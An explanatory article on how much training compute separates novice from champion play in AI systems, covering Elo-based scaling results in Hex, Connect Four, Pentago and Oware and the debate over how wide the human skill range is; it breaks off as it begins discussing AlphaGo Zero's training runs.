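# How Much Training Compute Separates Novice from Champion Performance in AI

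## What it means to measure the human range in training compute

The compute width of the human skill range is the factor by which training compute has to grow, using the same training method, to take an AI system from novice to champion level at a task such as playing a game. A laboratory could cover a factor of ten with one larger training run, but a factor of a billion might take developers decades, during which their models would beat some people and lose to others.

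A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the process that sets them. Larger networks and networks trained for longer usually perform better, and in several areas the improvement follows a regular curve, which researchers call a scaling law. If the curve passes through the range of human skill, researchers can use it to measure how much more training compute a system needs to perform like a champion than like a novice.

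### Counting the arithmetic

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", but in practice researchers count multiplications and additions. FLOPS with a capital S normally means operations per second, which measures a chip's speed rather than an amount of work. However, *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) notes that many papers, especially in computer vision, use FLOPS for a plain number of operations.

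Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. Developers often do not publish it. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a database of notable models and reconstructs the figure where it can, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main ways of doing so. The preferred one counts operations. Running one training example through a network takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs twice as much again. That makes six in all:

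training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs

An epoch is one complete pass through the data. Training a language model with 1 billion parameters for one epoch on 20 billion tokens (fragments of words) takes about 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

The other way to estimate training compute starts from the hardware. For the image model ImageGPT, Epoch AI multiplies 2,500 chip-days by 86,400 seconds a day, by the chip's top speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and by 0.3, because real training runs reach only part of the top speed. The product is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for these estimates extend a factor of 3 in either direction for the best, 10 for the middling and 31 for the most speculative.

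Test-time compute is the computation that a model uses after training, while it plays or answers. A game program uses it to search through possible continuations, and a language model uses it to reason for longer. Training and test-time compute are easy to confuse in self-play, where a system learns a game by playing against itself. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play algorithm for board games, searches before every move, both in its training games and in its matches after training. The search in the training games counts as training compute and can make up nearly all of it. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on the small board games Connect Four and Pentago. Their runs had about 2,000 forward passes for each backward pass, so they left the optimisation steps out of their count of training compute.

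### The width as a logarithm

Ratios of training compute get large quickly, so it is convenient to take logarithms. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. The compute width is

W = log10(C_champion / C_novice)

where C_champion and C_novice are the training compute that the method needs for champion and for novice level. A ratio of 1,000 gives a width of 3 OOMs. Some authors count in doublings instead, and since ten is about 2^3.32, the conversion is W × 3.32. Three OOMs are about ten doublings.

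Because W depends only on a ratio, some differences in how researchers count operations don't affect it. Counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations instead of one doubles the total compute, but the width stays the same if the convention is the same at both ends. Independent errors do not cancel. Two of Epoch AI's best estimates, each accurate to within about half an OOM, give a width accurate to within about 0.7 OOMs if the errors are unrelated (the square root of 0.5² + 0.5²). For two of its speculative estimates, the uncertainty is about 2.1 OOMs, which could be larger than a narrow range itself.

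### From ratings to compute

Researchers rarely have a pair of models that sit exactly at novice and champion level. In games they can get round this with a rating scale. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player a number such that the difference between two numbers predicts the result of a game. If one player leads another by d points, the leader's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

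with a win counting 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. The international chess federation publishes an official conversion table in its rating regulations, FIDE (2023), and it agrees closely with the formula:

| Rating lead | Expected score, formula | Expected score, FIDE table |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The small disagreement at 400 points arises because FIDE still uses Elo's original table, which is based on a normal distribution, while the formula uses a logistic curve. Under the formula, a 400-point lead means the stronger player is expected to score ten times as many points as the opponent.

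Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction. Ratings from two different pools of players can't be compared until someone links the pools.

Now suppose that, over some stretch, a model's rating rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute, at S points per OOM. The champion-level model then has a rating higher than the novice-level model's by S × W, and it follows that

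W = (rating gap) / S

Suppose novice and champion are 2,000 points apart and each tenfold increase in training compute adds 500 points. Then W = 2,000 / 500 = 4 OOMs, so the champion-level model needs 10,000 times the training compute of the novice-level model, or about 13 doublings. Each doubling adds about 150 points, enough for the stronger model to expect 70% of the score against the weaker. Halving the slope S to 250 would double W to 8 OOMs. A slope of 500 is plausible, since *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found roughly that value for AlphaZero agents at Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board.

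Neumann and Gros point out that the Elo scale is itself logarithmic, which helps explain why a rating might rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Elo is based on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength γ and sets the expected score of player i against player j at γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j). The rating is 400 × log10(γ). A straight line of slope S against log compute is therefore a power law, with strength proportional to compute raised to the power S/400. In the invented case the exponent is 1.25, so ten times the compute multiplies strength by about 18, and the full 4 OOMs multiply it by 100,000.

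In Jones's data, the straight line covers only the middle of the curve. The curve is flat at the bottom, where models with too little training play no better than random, and at the top, where they play perfectly. Neumann and Gros likewise found that the line held only up to the point of optimal play. Dividing a rating gap by S therefore gives the right width only if both the novice and the champion fall on the straight part of the curve.

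A 2,000-point rating gap is impractical to measure by direct play. The standard Elo formula gives the weaker player about one point in 100,000 games (Jones says one in a million, which is ten times too small), and nobody is going to play enough games to check. FIDE's table stops distinguishing scores at 735 points, beyond which it gives the stronger player 1.0. Ratings this far apart come from chains of players in between, on the assumption that if A is better than B by some margin and B is better than C, the margins add up. Jones was concerned enough about this to play a limited number of games between every agent and one top-rated agent. The resulting curves were noisier but had a similar shape.

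### Why not just use years

The older way to measure the human range is in years. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) observed that chess programs took about four decades to get from beating beginners to beating Garry Kasparov, and that backgammon programs took about two. Later figures from AI Impacts, a project that studies the history of AI progress, are around 50 years for chess and over 30 for Go. These durations are much easier to establish than anything about compute.

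But measuring the range in years mixes up how wide it is with how fast the field was moving. Grace acknowledged this problem and allowed that hardware might have driven most of the progress in chess and Go, while other things would drive progress in more general systems. If so, the forty years that chess took reflect the pace of twentieth-century hardware progress as much as the width of the range in chess.

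A range measured in training compute can be converted into years for any assumed rate of compute growth. With the method fixed, the hypothetical range of 4 OOMs takes 13.3 doublings to cross, or about 27 years if the compute in the largest training runs doubles every two years. If budgets and hardware together make that compute grow fourfold a year, which is 0.6 OOMs, crossing the same range takes under seven years. How fast compute has actually grown is a separate empirical question.

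People who forecast AI progress already use units of this kind, often on thin evidence. They usually measure effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* offers a guess of about 1.2 standard deviations of human skill within a profession per OOM. A LessWrong post, *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, proposes about 50 IQ points, or 3.3 standard deviations, per OOM. It concludes that nearly the whole human range of IQ (90 points, from three standard deviations below the mean to three above) spans close to two OOMs. It estimates a gain of about 50 points a year at the recent growth rate of effective compute, and about 7 a year if compute merely doubled every two years.

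The post gives a range of 25 to 100 points per OOM for the exchange rate, so the 90 points could span 0.9 to 3.6 OOMs. Neither guess is a measurement of W, and the two describe different populations, since one is about the members of a single profession and the other is about everyone.

### What has to stay fixed

The width of the human range is well defined only if four things stay fixed: the test-time compute, the algorithm, the way compute is divided between model size and training length, and the endpoints. The ratio can still be calculated when one of these is wrong, so the error is easy to miss.

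Test-time compute matters because using more of it can make a player stronger. Jones trained Hex agents, varied how much they searched during play, and found that ten times more training compute could replace about fifteen times as much test-time compute at the same level of play. So if the champion-level model in the invented example used fifteen times as much test-time compute as the novice-level one, it would need only about a tenth of the training compute it otherwise would, and the apparent width would shrink from 4 OOMs to 3.

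Using the wrong slope causes an even larger error. Grace reports that chess programs gained 30 to 60 points per doubling of hardware, or about 100 to 200 per OOM. Programs of that period used the hardware mostly to search during play. Dividing a 2,000-point gap by 100 to 200 points per OOM therefore gives 10 to 20 OOMs of mostly search compute, not training compute.

The usual remedy is to give every model the same number of search steps. Jones used 64. Neumann and Gros used 300, as did *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), which extended the work to two more games. FLOP per move still vary, because each step runs the network once and a larger network uses more FLOP per run. In Neumann and Gros's fit, the best network size grows as training compute to the power of about 0.62, so over 4 OOMs of training compute, both the network and the FLOP per move grow roughly 300-fold. When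 they instead gave fully trained Connect Four agents equal FLOP per move, ratings rose less steeply with network size, and the largest agents no longer followed the trend. Both conventions are defensible, but they may give different widths for the human range.

The algorithm has to stay fixed because newer methods reach the same performance with less compute. Suppose that a novice-level model from 2020 used 10^18 FLOP and a champion-level model from 2023 used 10^21. The raw ratio is 3 OOMs. If methods became three times more efficient each year, the later model would have needed 27 times as much compute with the 2020 method, so the range with the method held fixed is about 4.4 OOMs. This correction is hard to make with confidence because published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain in the main training phase of language models run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, according to Epoch AI's *The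 least understood driver of AI progress*. Over three years, those extremes would add 0.1 and 7.4 OOMs to the raw ratio.

A developer can use the same amount of compute to train a large network briefly or a small one for a long time, and the two will not play equally well. In Jones's experiments, each training run improved for a while and then levelled off, some far below perfect play. A network that levels off below champion level never reaches it, however long it trains, so the width is undefined for that network. Jones, and later Neumann and Gros, therefore used the compute frontier, which is the best performance that any model in the family reached at each level of training compute. Along the frontier, network size grows with compute, and Neumann and Gros found that the most efficient runs stop long before the network has finished improving. Measuring the width over one network's long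 training run can give a different answer.

The endpoints are the simplest of the four to state and probably the easiest to abuse. At 500 points per OOM, picking a novice who is 500 points stronger reduces the width by a whole OOM. The experiments don't supply the endpoints either. Jones's scale for Hex runs from random play to perfect play and doesn't include human players.

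## Who counts as a novice and who as a champion

The compute width of human chess depends on who counts as the novice. The obvious endpoints are a beginner and the world champion. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* puts them at about 800 and 2800 Elo, and describes this range as conservative. The gap is 2,000 points, as in the invented example above, so at 500 points per OOM the range would be 4 OOMs wide. A researcher who instead chose a club player rated 1800 as the novice would get 2 OOMs, and one who chose a professional rated 2500 would get 0.6.

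People who write about "the human range" usually mean one of four ranges, often without specifying which:

| Range | Person at the bottom | What separates that person from the champion |
|---|---|---|
| All people | Someone who never learned the rules | Teaching, practice and talent |
| Regular players | A beginner who plays | Practice and talent |
| People after long training | The least able person after years of practice | Mostly talent |
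| Working professionals | The weakest person who makes a living at it | Whatever differences survive selection |

If the range includes people who have never learned the game, its width isn't well defined. Someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can at best move at random, and an untrained network can do that too, so C_novice is zero and the ratio is infinite. Placing the novice slightly above random play doesn't help much, because the curve is nearly flat there and a tiny change in the chosen skill level greatly changes C_novice.

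The choice of endpoints affects durations just as strongly. Scott Alexander's blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives an example from Go. In 1997 the best Go program beat an eleven-year-old, but only with a handicap of 11 extra stones on the board from the start. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional without a handicap. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Going from novice to champion took almost twenty years if the child is the novice, but about six months if a professional is.

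### The dispute over whether the range is narrow

The best-known argument for a narrow range comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for writing about the dangers of AI. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he contrasts two pictures of intelligence. The everyday picture is a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. In Yudkowsky's picture, a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein are all close together near the left end of a line that continues far to the right.

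Yudkowsky measures distance by brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ by minor genetic changes at most, while the chimp's brain is much further from either. He also thinks there is plenty of room above Einstein, because evolution did not shape human brains for research, and people need all their concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the picture at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky's reply relies largely on the superminds of science fiction, and he admits that generalising from fiction is a fallacy, but his argument from brain design doesn't depend on that reply.

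If the range is this narrow, AI could cross it very quickly. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* explains that, in that case, a system that reaches the village idiot's level would probably pass Einstein's soon after, and people would have little warning.

Katja Grace, on the AI Impacts blog in 2015, called it "superficially plausible" to infer from the similarity of human brains that human abilities fall in a narrow band. In a longer reply, AI Impacts looks at performance on tasks instead of brain design. It observes that on most tasks some people perform about as badly as possible, and that they are not isolated outliers. The best are often many times better than the mediocre. In a 1957 study of laboratories, William Shockley found that the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year's Putnam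 competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100.

The reply also notes that chess programs took decades to cross the human range, which they should have crossed quickly if it were narrow. Programs for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* did go from the lower end of champion level to beating the best champion in two or three years, but AI Impacts would be surprised if the distance from beginner to champion were less than four times as long. It concedes that most of its cases are board games and that general intelligence may behave differently, for example because training may matter less.

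Yudkowsky and AI Impacts mostly discuss different ranges. Yudkowsky compares all people by the brains they were born with, and sets their differences against the range of all possible minds. His argument also depends on the premise that whoever can build one brain is close to being able to build another of similar design. AI Impacts mainly compares regular players, from beginner to champion, along with some working professionals such as Shockley's researchers. Practice accounts for part of the variation among both the players and the professionals. The AI Impacts argument depends on the premise that future AI will pass through the human range much as game programs did. People could have very similar brains and still differ greatly in chess skill.

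AI Impacts disputes Yudkowsky's further premise, arguing that harmful mutations enter the human genome in every generation and that some of them damage cognition. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, even if the machine was hard to design and adding a random part wouldn't improve it. Runners also have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. AI Impacts acknowledges that the mutation argument also weakens its own case. Mutations would make people vary in ability however hard it was to build a better mind, so the variation is weak evidence about how fast AI will progress.

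Minds of very similar design can need very different amounts of compute, which weakens the narrow-range argument when the range is measured in compute. The Hex agents that Jones trained, for example, all used the same algorithm, yet they ranged from random to perfect play. The wide-range argument doesn't settle how wide the range is in compute either, since it measures the range in years.

Alexander, who had once found Yudkowsky's picture convincing, tried to reconcile it with the record. One of his theories is that chess uses only a small part of the brain's power. He imagines a child with an expensive computer that is locked to run only Minecraft, so the child builds a slow calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Beginners may play chess on a similarly clumsy emulation, while masters use more of the brain directly. The gap between beginners and masters would then be wide in chess and narrow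 in tasks for which the brain evolved. Alexander himself objects that driving seems to be such a task, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

Another of Alexander's theories is that the range really is wide, even compared with the gaps between species. He cites encephalization quotients, which compare brain size with what body size would predict, of 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimp to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimp if the quotients are subtracted (5 against 2), but smaller if they are divided (a factor of 3 against a factor of 5). Division is the closer analogy because the compute width is a ratio, but nobody has shown that these quotients track anything like training compute.

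### Kyu, dan and the ten-stone guess

Go ranks illustrate the difference between untrained and trained ranges. Beginners start between 30 and 20 kyu, and the number falls to 1 kyu as they improve. The next rank is 1 dan, and from there the numbers rise. A beginner is therefore 20 to 30 ranks below 1 dan. Professionals have a separate series of dan ranks that normally ends at 9. Among amateurs, each rank of difference is worth roughly one handicap stone to the weaker player. According to AI Impacts, the gaps between ranks seem to be smaller near the top, so counting ranks exaggerates the distance between strong players.

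The range of human skill is much narrower if everyone has trained. In the forum discussion under *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, one participant asked how to estimate the time AI would need to cross the human range, given the history of Go. Another replied that Go took decades only if the range starts with people who don't play at all. This commenter guessed that the median person could reach a few amateur dan with extensive training. The distance from an unusually bad player to the best would then be about 10 stones.

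The same commenter estimated that one stone is worth about one doubling of model size, for networks near AlphaZero's size and strength. The ten-stone range therefore spans ten doublings, or a factor of about 1,000 in model size. The commenter called the stone-to-doubling conversion a "rough guess" and gave no data for either number.

A factor of 1,000 in size is 3 OOMs of parameters, but training compute also depends on how many examples the network trains on. There are three simple cases:

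- If every network trains on the same number of examples, compute grows in proportion to size, and the width is 3 OOMs.
- If the best size grows as compute to the power of 0.62, as in Neumann and Gros's fit for small board games, compute grows as size to the power of 1/0.62, or about 1.61. The width is 3.01 × 1.61 ≈ 4.9 OOMs, a factor of about 70,000.
- If the number of examples grows in proportion to size, compute grows as the square of size, and the width is 6 OOMs.

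The comment gives no reason to favour one of these over the others. Part of the gain might also come from test-time compute, since FLOP per move would grow about 1,000-fold too. Training compute also depends on the training method. The AI researcher Eric Jang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that David Wu's Go program KataGo cut the compute needed to train a very strong player 40-fold, or by 1.6 OOMs. Two Go networks of the same size may therefore have needed very different amounts of compute to train.

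### Rank and standard deviation

Most professions have nothing like Elo ratings or handicap stones. To compare people across professions, forecasters can use rank (the best surgeon, the thousandth best) or the number of standard deviations (SDs) above the profession's median. The SD is a measure of spread, and in a normal distribution about 16% of people are more than one SD above the median. If skill is normally distributed, the two scales are linked by

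rank ≈ N × (1 − Φ(z))

where N is the number of people in the profession, z is the number of SDs above the median, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z.

Redwood Research uses the example of a field with 2 million people. At 5 SDs the formula gives a rank of 0.57, which means that the best person on two Earths would be about that good. The best person on 500 Earths would be at 6 SDs, and the best on 400,000 Earths at 7. Redwood Research guesses that human variability runs out at around 7 to 9 SDs. For a single Earth the formula gives:

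| Rank among 2 million | SDs above the median |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 200,000 | 1.28 |
| 20,000 | 2.33 |
| 2,000 | 3.09 |
| 200 | 3.72 |
| 20 | 4.26 |
| 1 | 4.89 |

How large the gap among top performers looks depends on the scale. Someone who rises from 2,000th place to first passes 1,999 people, which is 0.2% of the places between the median and the top. The same climb covers 1.8 of the 4.89 SDs in that range, or 37%, and 3.3 of the 6 tenfold improvements in rank, or 55%. At Redwood Research's guess of 1.2 SDs per OOM of effective compute, it would take 1.5 of the 4.1 OOMs needed for the whole range. A forecaster who thinks in percentiles could easily dismiss this climb as negligible.

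An SD scale built from ranks also doesn't measure how much better the top people's work is. Shockley's best researchers would have the same rank, and so the same number of SDs, whether they were twice or a hundred times as productive as the least productive.

Both scales also depend on who is in the profession. If 2 million people join the field and all of them are worse than everyone already in it, the person formerly at the median moves to the 75th percentile, 0.67 SDs above the new median, and the best person moves from 4.89 to 5.03. The distance between those two people shrinks from 4.89 to about 4.35 SDs, although neither person's skill has changed. In chess, an influx of beginners would not change the champion's expected score against any given opponent, so the Elo gap between the two players would stay the same.

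## Elo gained per doubling of compute in small board games

Small board games are the easiest place to measure how much skill a doubling of training compute adds. Players can be rated by Elo, researchers can train hundreds of models with modest compute, and some of the games have programs that play perfectly. Jones measured the effect of compute in Hex, and Neumann and Gros measured it in Connect Four and Pentago. Both studies used AlphaZero, so their results describe how Elo rises with compute for that one algorithm.

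### How AlphaZero learns a game

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through future moves. The network takes a board position and produces two outputs. The value, v, estimates the result of the game from that position, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The policy, p, gives each legal move a probability. Training starts with random parameters and repeats a loop:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it searches the possible continuations, following moves that have had a high average value so far. Moves that the policy favours and the search has rarely tried get a bonus. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the estimate enters the averages for the moves that led there.
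2. After a fixed number of search steps, the program picks a move, with a preference for those that the search tried most often.
3. When the game ends, the program stores each position together with π, the share of search steps that went to each move, and z, the final result (1, 0 or −1).
4. An optimiser adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error (z − v)² − Σ π log p. The squared term pulls the value towards the actual results, and the logarithmic term pulls the policy towards the moves that the search preferred.
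5. The updated network plays the next games.

The loop works because the network plays better with search than without it, so it always has a slightly stronger player to imitate and needs no human games.

### The Hex experiment

Jones chose Hex because a larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules, and because the rules are simple enough to run very fast on a GPU. The experiment covered boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and about 200 models, ranging from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. The limit on training compute rose from 10^12 FLOP on the smallest board to 10^17 FLOP on the largest. Training all the models took about 500 GPU-hours.

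During the runs, Jones saved 2,800 checkpoints, or copies of a model partway through training. Each checkpoint played 1,024 games against every other checkpoint for the same board, half with each colour, for a total of about 700 million games. Swapping colours compensated for the first player's advantage, which people usually cancel with a rule that Jones left out.

These games give only relative ratings. To anchor them, Jones had the best agents play 128 games against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. The agents scored about half the points, and Jones set the rating for perfect play at zero, so weaker agents have negative ratings.

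On every board, the compute frontier starts flat, then rises, and levels off at zero. Jones fitted it with three pieces, where b is the length of the board's side and C is training compute in FLOP:

plateau = −270 × b + 570

incline = 510 × log10(C) − 430 × b − 4,400

rating = the incline, but never below the plateau or above 0

Elo rises by 510 points for each tenfold increase in compute, which Jones rounds to 500. A doubling is 0.301 of an order of magnitude, so it adds 510 × 0.301 ≈ 154 points.

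The model assumes the same slope for all seven boards, and this assumption is fairly well supported. When Jones fitted the model to only the smaller boards, it predicted the frontiers on the larger boards well, and the error shrank exponentially as more boards went into the fit. Ratings also rose smoothly with compute. Jones had wondered whether they would jump at some level, as they might if a game-playing model learned a key insight.

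The exact slope is less certain than its two-digit precision suggests. Jones found a bug in how the code calculated a constant and thinks it probably affected the results.

### From random to perfect play

The fitted parameters can be turned into widths. On the 9×9 board, random play has a rating of −270 × 9 + 570 = −1,860. Climbing from there to zero at 510 points per OOM takes 1,860 / 510 ≈ 3.6 OOMs, or about 12 doublings. On the 3×3 board random play is at −240, and the climb takes only 0.5 OOMs. Jones does not state these widths. They follow from the fit, as do the compute figures in this table:

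| Board | Rating of random play | Compute where ratings start to rise (FLOP) | Compute for perfect play (FLOP) | Width (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −240 | 5 × 10^10 | 1 × 10^11 | 0.5 |
| 5×5 | −780 | 2 × 10^11 | 7 × 10^12 | 1.5 |
| 7×7 | −1,320 | 9 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^14 | 2.6 |
| 9×9 | −1,860 | 4 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^16 | 3.6 |

The fit has sharp corners where the true curves bend gradually, so going from slightly better than random to nearly perfect play probably takes somewhat more compute than the fit suggests.

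Jones writes that each step in board size adds 500 Elo points to the distance from random to perfect play and quadruples the compute needed to improve on random play. The fitted parameters instead give 270 points and a factor of two, since (430 − 270) / 510 ≈ 0.31 OOMs. Jones also reports a sevenfold increase in the compute needed for perfect play, which follows from the parameters, since 430 / 510 ≈ 0.84 OOMs.

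The discrepancy greatly affects the width. Starting from 0.5 OOMs on the 3×3 board, six steps of 500 points would make the 9×9 width about 6.4 OOMs, while fourfold growth per step at the bottom and sevenfold growth at the top would make it 1.9. The fitted parameters are the better guide, because steps of 500 points would put random play on the 9×9 board more than 3,000 points below perfect play, and the ratings in Jones's graphs only go down to about −2,000.

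### Drawing random numbers

Jones offers a simpler way to remember the slope, which is that an agent with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two thirds of the games. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a toy model gives the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and whoever draws the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with two wins two thirds of the time.

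Hex might work similarly. Training could give each agent a number of strategies proportional to its compute, and whichever agent finds the better strategy would win. Jones treats the correspondence as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

The match is also only approximate. With n draws against m, the first player wins with probability n / (n + m). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with strength equal to compute, and it implies a slope of exactly 400 points per OOM, or 120 per doubling. The Hex slope is steeper, at 154 points per doubling, so an agent with twice the compute wins 71% of the time. The difference is small over one doubling but accumulates. At 400 points per OOM, going from random to perfect play on the 9×9 board would take 4.7 OOMs instead of 3.6, or about ten times as much compute.

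### Training in place of search

All of these ratings come from agents that searched 64 positions per move. In a further experiment on the 9×9 board, Jones varied the search from 1 position to 512 and fitted the least training and test-time compute that would reach a given rating:

log10(test) = −1.2 × log10(train) + 0.004 × Elo + 29

At a fixed rating, a tenfold increase in training compute reduces the test-time compute needed by a factor of 10^1.2, or about 16. Jones reports about 15. This trade-off holds until the search is down to a single position.

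Jones had expected the same improvement in play to take much less test-time compute than training compute, and was surprised that the two could replace each other so easily. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position the agent might meet.

If test-time compute is held constant, the same formula gives a gain of 1.2 / 0.004 = 300 rating points per OOM of training compute (between about 260 and 360, given how coarsely the coefficients are rounded). Agents that all search 64 positions gain much more, 510 points per OOM, probably because those with more training have larger networks and so also use more test-time compute. Jones's graph of the trade-off covers ratings from −1,500 to −250. Covering that range takes about 2.5 OOMs of training compute if every agent searches the same number of positions, and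 about 4.2 if every agent uses the same test-time FLOP.

### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros chose two structurally different games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five marbles on a 6×6 board and end every turn by rotating one quarter of the board. Players have at most 7 possible moves per turn in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. Neumann and Gros used networks with hidden layers of 4 to 256 neurons and trained each configuration six times from different random starting points. The final rating pools contained 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents.

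In both games, the frontier was a straight line in Elo against the logarithm of training compute. Since a rating is 400 times the logarithm of playing strength, such a line is a power law. If α is the exponent, agent i's expected score against agent j depends only on the ratio of their training compute:

E = 1 / (1 + (C_j / C_i)^α)

The exponent was 0.55 in both games. Multiplying it by 400 gives 220 Elo points per OOM. The appendix adds Oware, a traditional game in which players move seeds around a board and capture them, with an exponent of 0.37. For Hex, Neumann and Gros calculate an exponent of about 1.3 from Jones's results. The other columns of the table follow from the slopes:

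| Game | Exponent | Elo per OOM | Elo per doubling | Expected score with twice the compute | OOMs per 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.3 | 510 | 154 | 71% | 2.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 | 66 | 59% | 4.5 |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 66 | 59% | 4.5 |
| Oware | 0.37 | 148 | 45 | 56% | 6.8 |

A gap of 1,000 points takes about 100 times more compute in Hex and roughly 35,000 times more in Connect Four. Neumann and Gros don't know why. The cause may be the games themselves or the networks, since Jones varied both depth and width while Neumann and Gros kept depth constant. They also took nearly all their training settings from an example program and deliberately did not tune them. They warn that tuning could change the exponents, and consider the existence of a power law more important than its exact exponent. The identical figures for Connect Four and Pentago hint that some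 games share a slope, but two games are limited evidence.

The straight-line trends held up when Neumann and Gros tested them. Agents trained in the same way might share weaknesses, which would make their ratings a poor guide to how they perform against other opponents. To check this in Connect Four, they added varying amounts of randomness to a perfect player's choices, creating opponents at every level from perfect to random, and calculated ratings only from games involving these opponents. Ratings still rose in a straight line with the logarithm of network size, at almost the same slope. They also checked whether the frontier consisted of lucky runs, and found that averaging over the six repetitions changed the compute exponent only slightly.

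### When larger networks play worse

The Oware exponent is the least reliable of the four because the largest Oware networks played worse than medium-sized ones. That should not happen if training works, since a larger network can represent every strategy a smaller one can. These large networks never reached the compute frontier, so the fitted line excludes them.

Neumann and Gros first suspected that the board's input format caused the decline. They had seen a similar failure in a toy problem and fixed it with a rule from AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, under which a new version of the network takes over generating games only if it beats the current one. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, they found the same decline in checkers and looked for the cause in the positions that the agents see during training.

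In these games, a position's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law), so the hundredth most common position occurs about a hundredth as often as the most common one. This happens because almost every game passes through the same few openings before diverging. The networks learn the most common positions best, even though those are the hardest to work out by search.

In Connect Four and Pentago, the most common positions are nearly all from the opening. In Oware and checkers, players remove pieces as they go, so many games end in one of a small number of nearly empty boards. In Oware, more than 80% of positions outside roughly the 160 most common come from late in the game. Small networks lack the capacity to learn many of these late positions. Larger networks learn them, but their estimates for the openings get worse. In the largest Oware network, the error on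 early positions fell at first and then rose towards the end of training, while the error on late positions kept falling. This is a poor trade-off because a search can solve most endgames without the network.

Neumann and Gros hypothesize that the network becomes less accurate on openings first because the value of an opening changes as the players improve, while the value of a nearly finished game hardly changes. The evidence is weaker in checkers, where late positions become common more gradually, and removing all late positions from training did not solve the problem in Oware.

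Oware agents with different training settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play does not explain the decline. If a human champion were stronger than the best medium-sized network, making the network larger would not close the gap, and the width would be undefined for that method. Chess and Go may be less prone to this problem. Neumann and Gros point out that Go games typically end with many pieces on the board, and that checkmate can come while a chessboard is still relatively full.

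### Where people would fall on these scales

Neumann and Gros's scales, like Jones's for Hex, include no human ratings, but the Hex results do limit how wide the human range can be. Nobody plays better than perfectly, and few people who know the rules play worse than at random, so the range on a 9×9 board can't be much wider than 3.6 OOMs with Jones's method and a 64-position search. It could be far narrower. For example, if a novice were rated −1,000 and the champion −200, the range would be 800 / 510 ≈ 1.6 OOMs.

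In chess the problem is the reverse, because people have ratings but nobody knows the rating of perfect play. Borrowing a slope from a smaller game doesn't help much, because nothing in the small-game results indicates which slope chess would follow. The 2,000 points between a beginner and the world champion would take 3.9 OOMs of compute at the Hex slope, 9.1 at the Connect Four slope and 13.5 at the Oware slope. The largest estimate is more than a billion times as much compute as the smallest.

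## Placing human Go and chess players on machine training curves

Go and chess players have well-established ratings, and several groups have published enough about their self-play programs for us to estimate the training compute. In Go, at least, we can therefore place human players on a training curve and calculate how much compute separates them.

### The training runs

DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, in October 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had started from human games, but AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe two training runs in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The smaller run trained a network of 20 blocks, or groups of layers, for three days, and the larger trained one of 40 blocks for 40 days.

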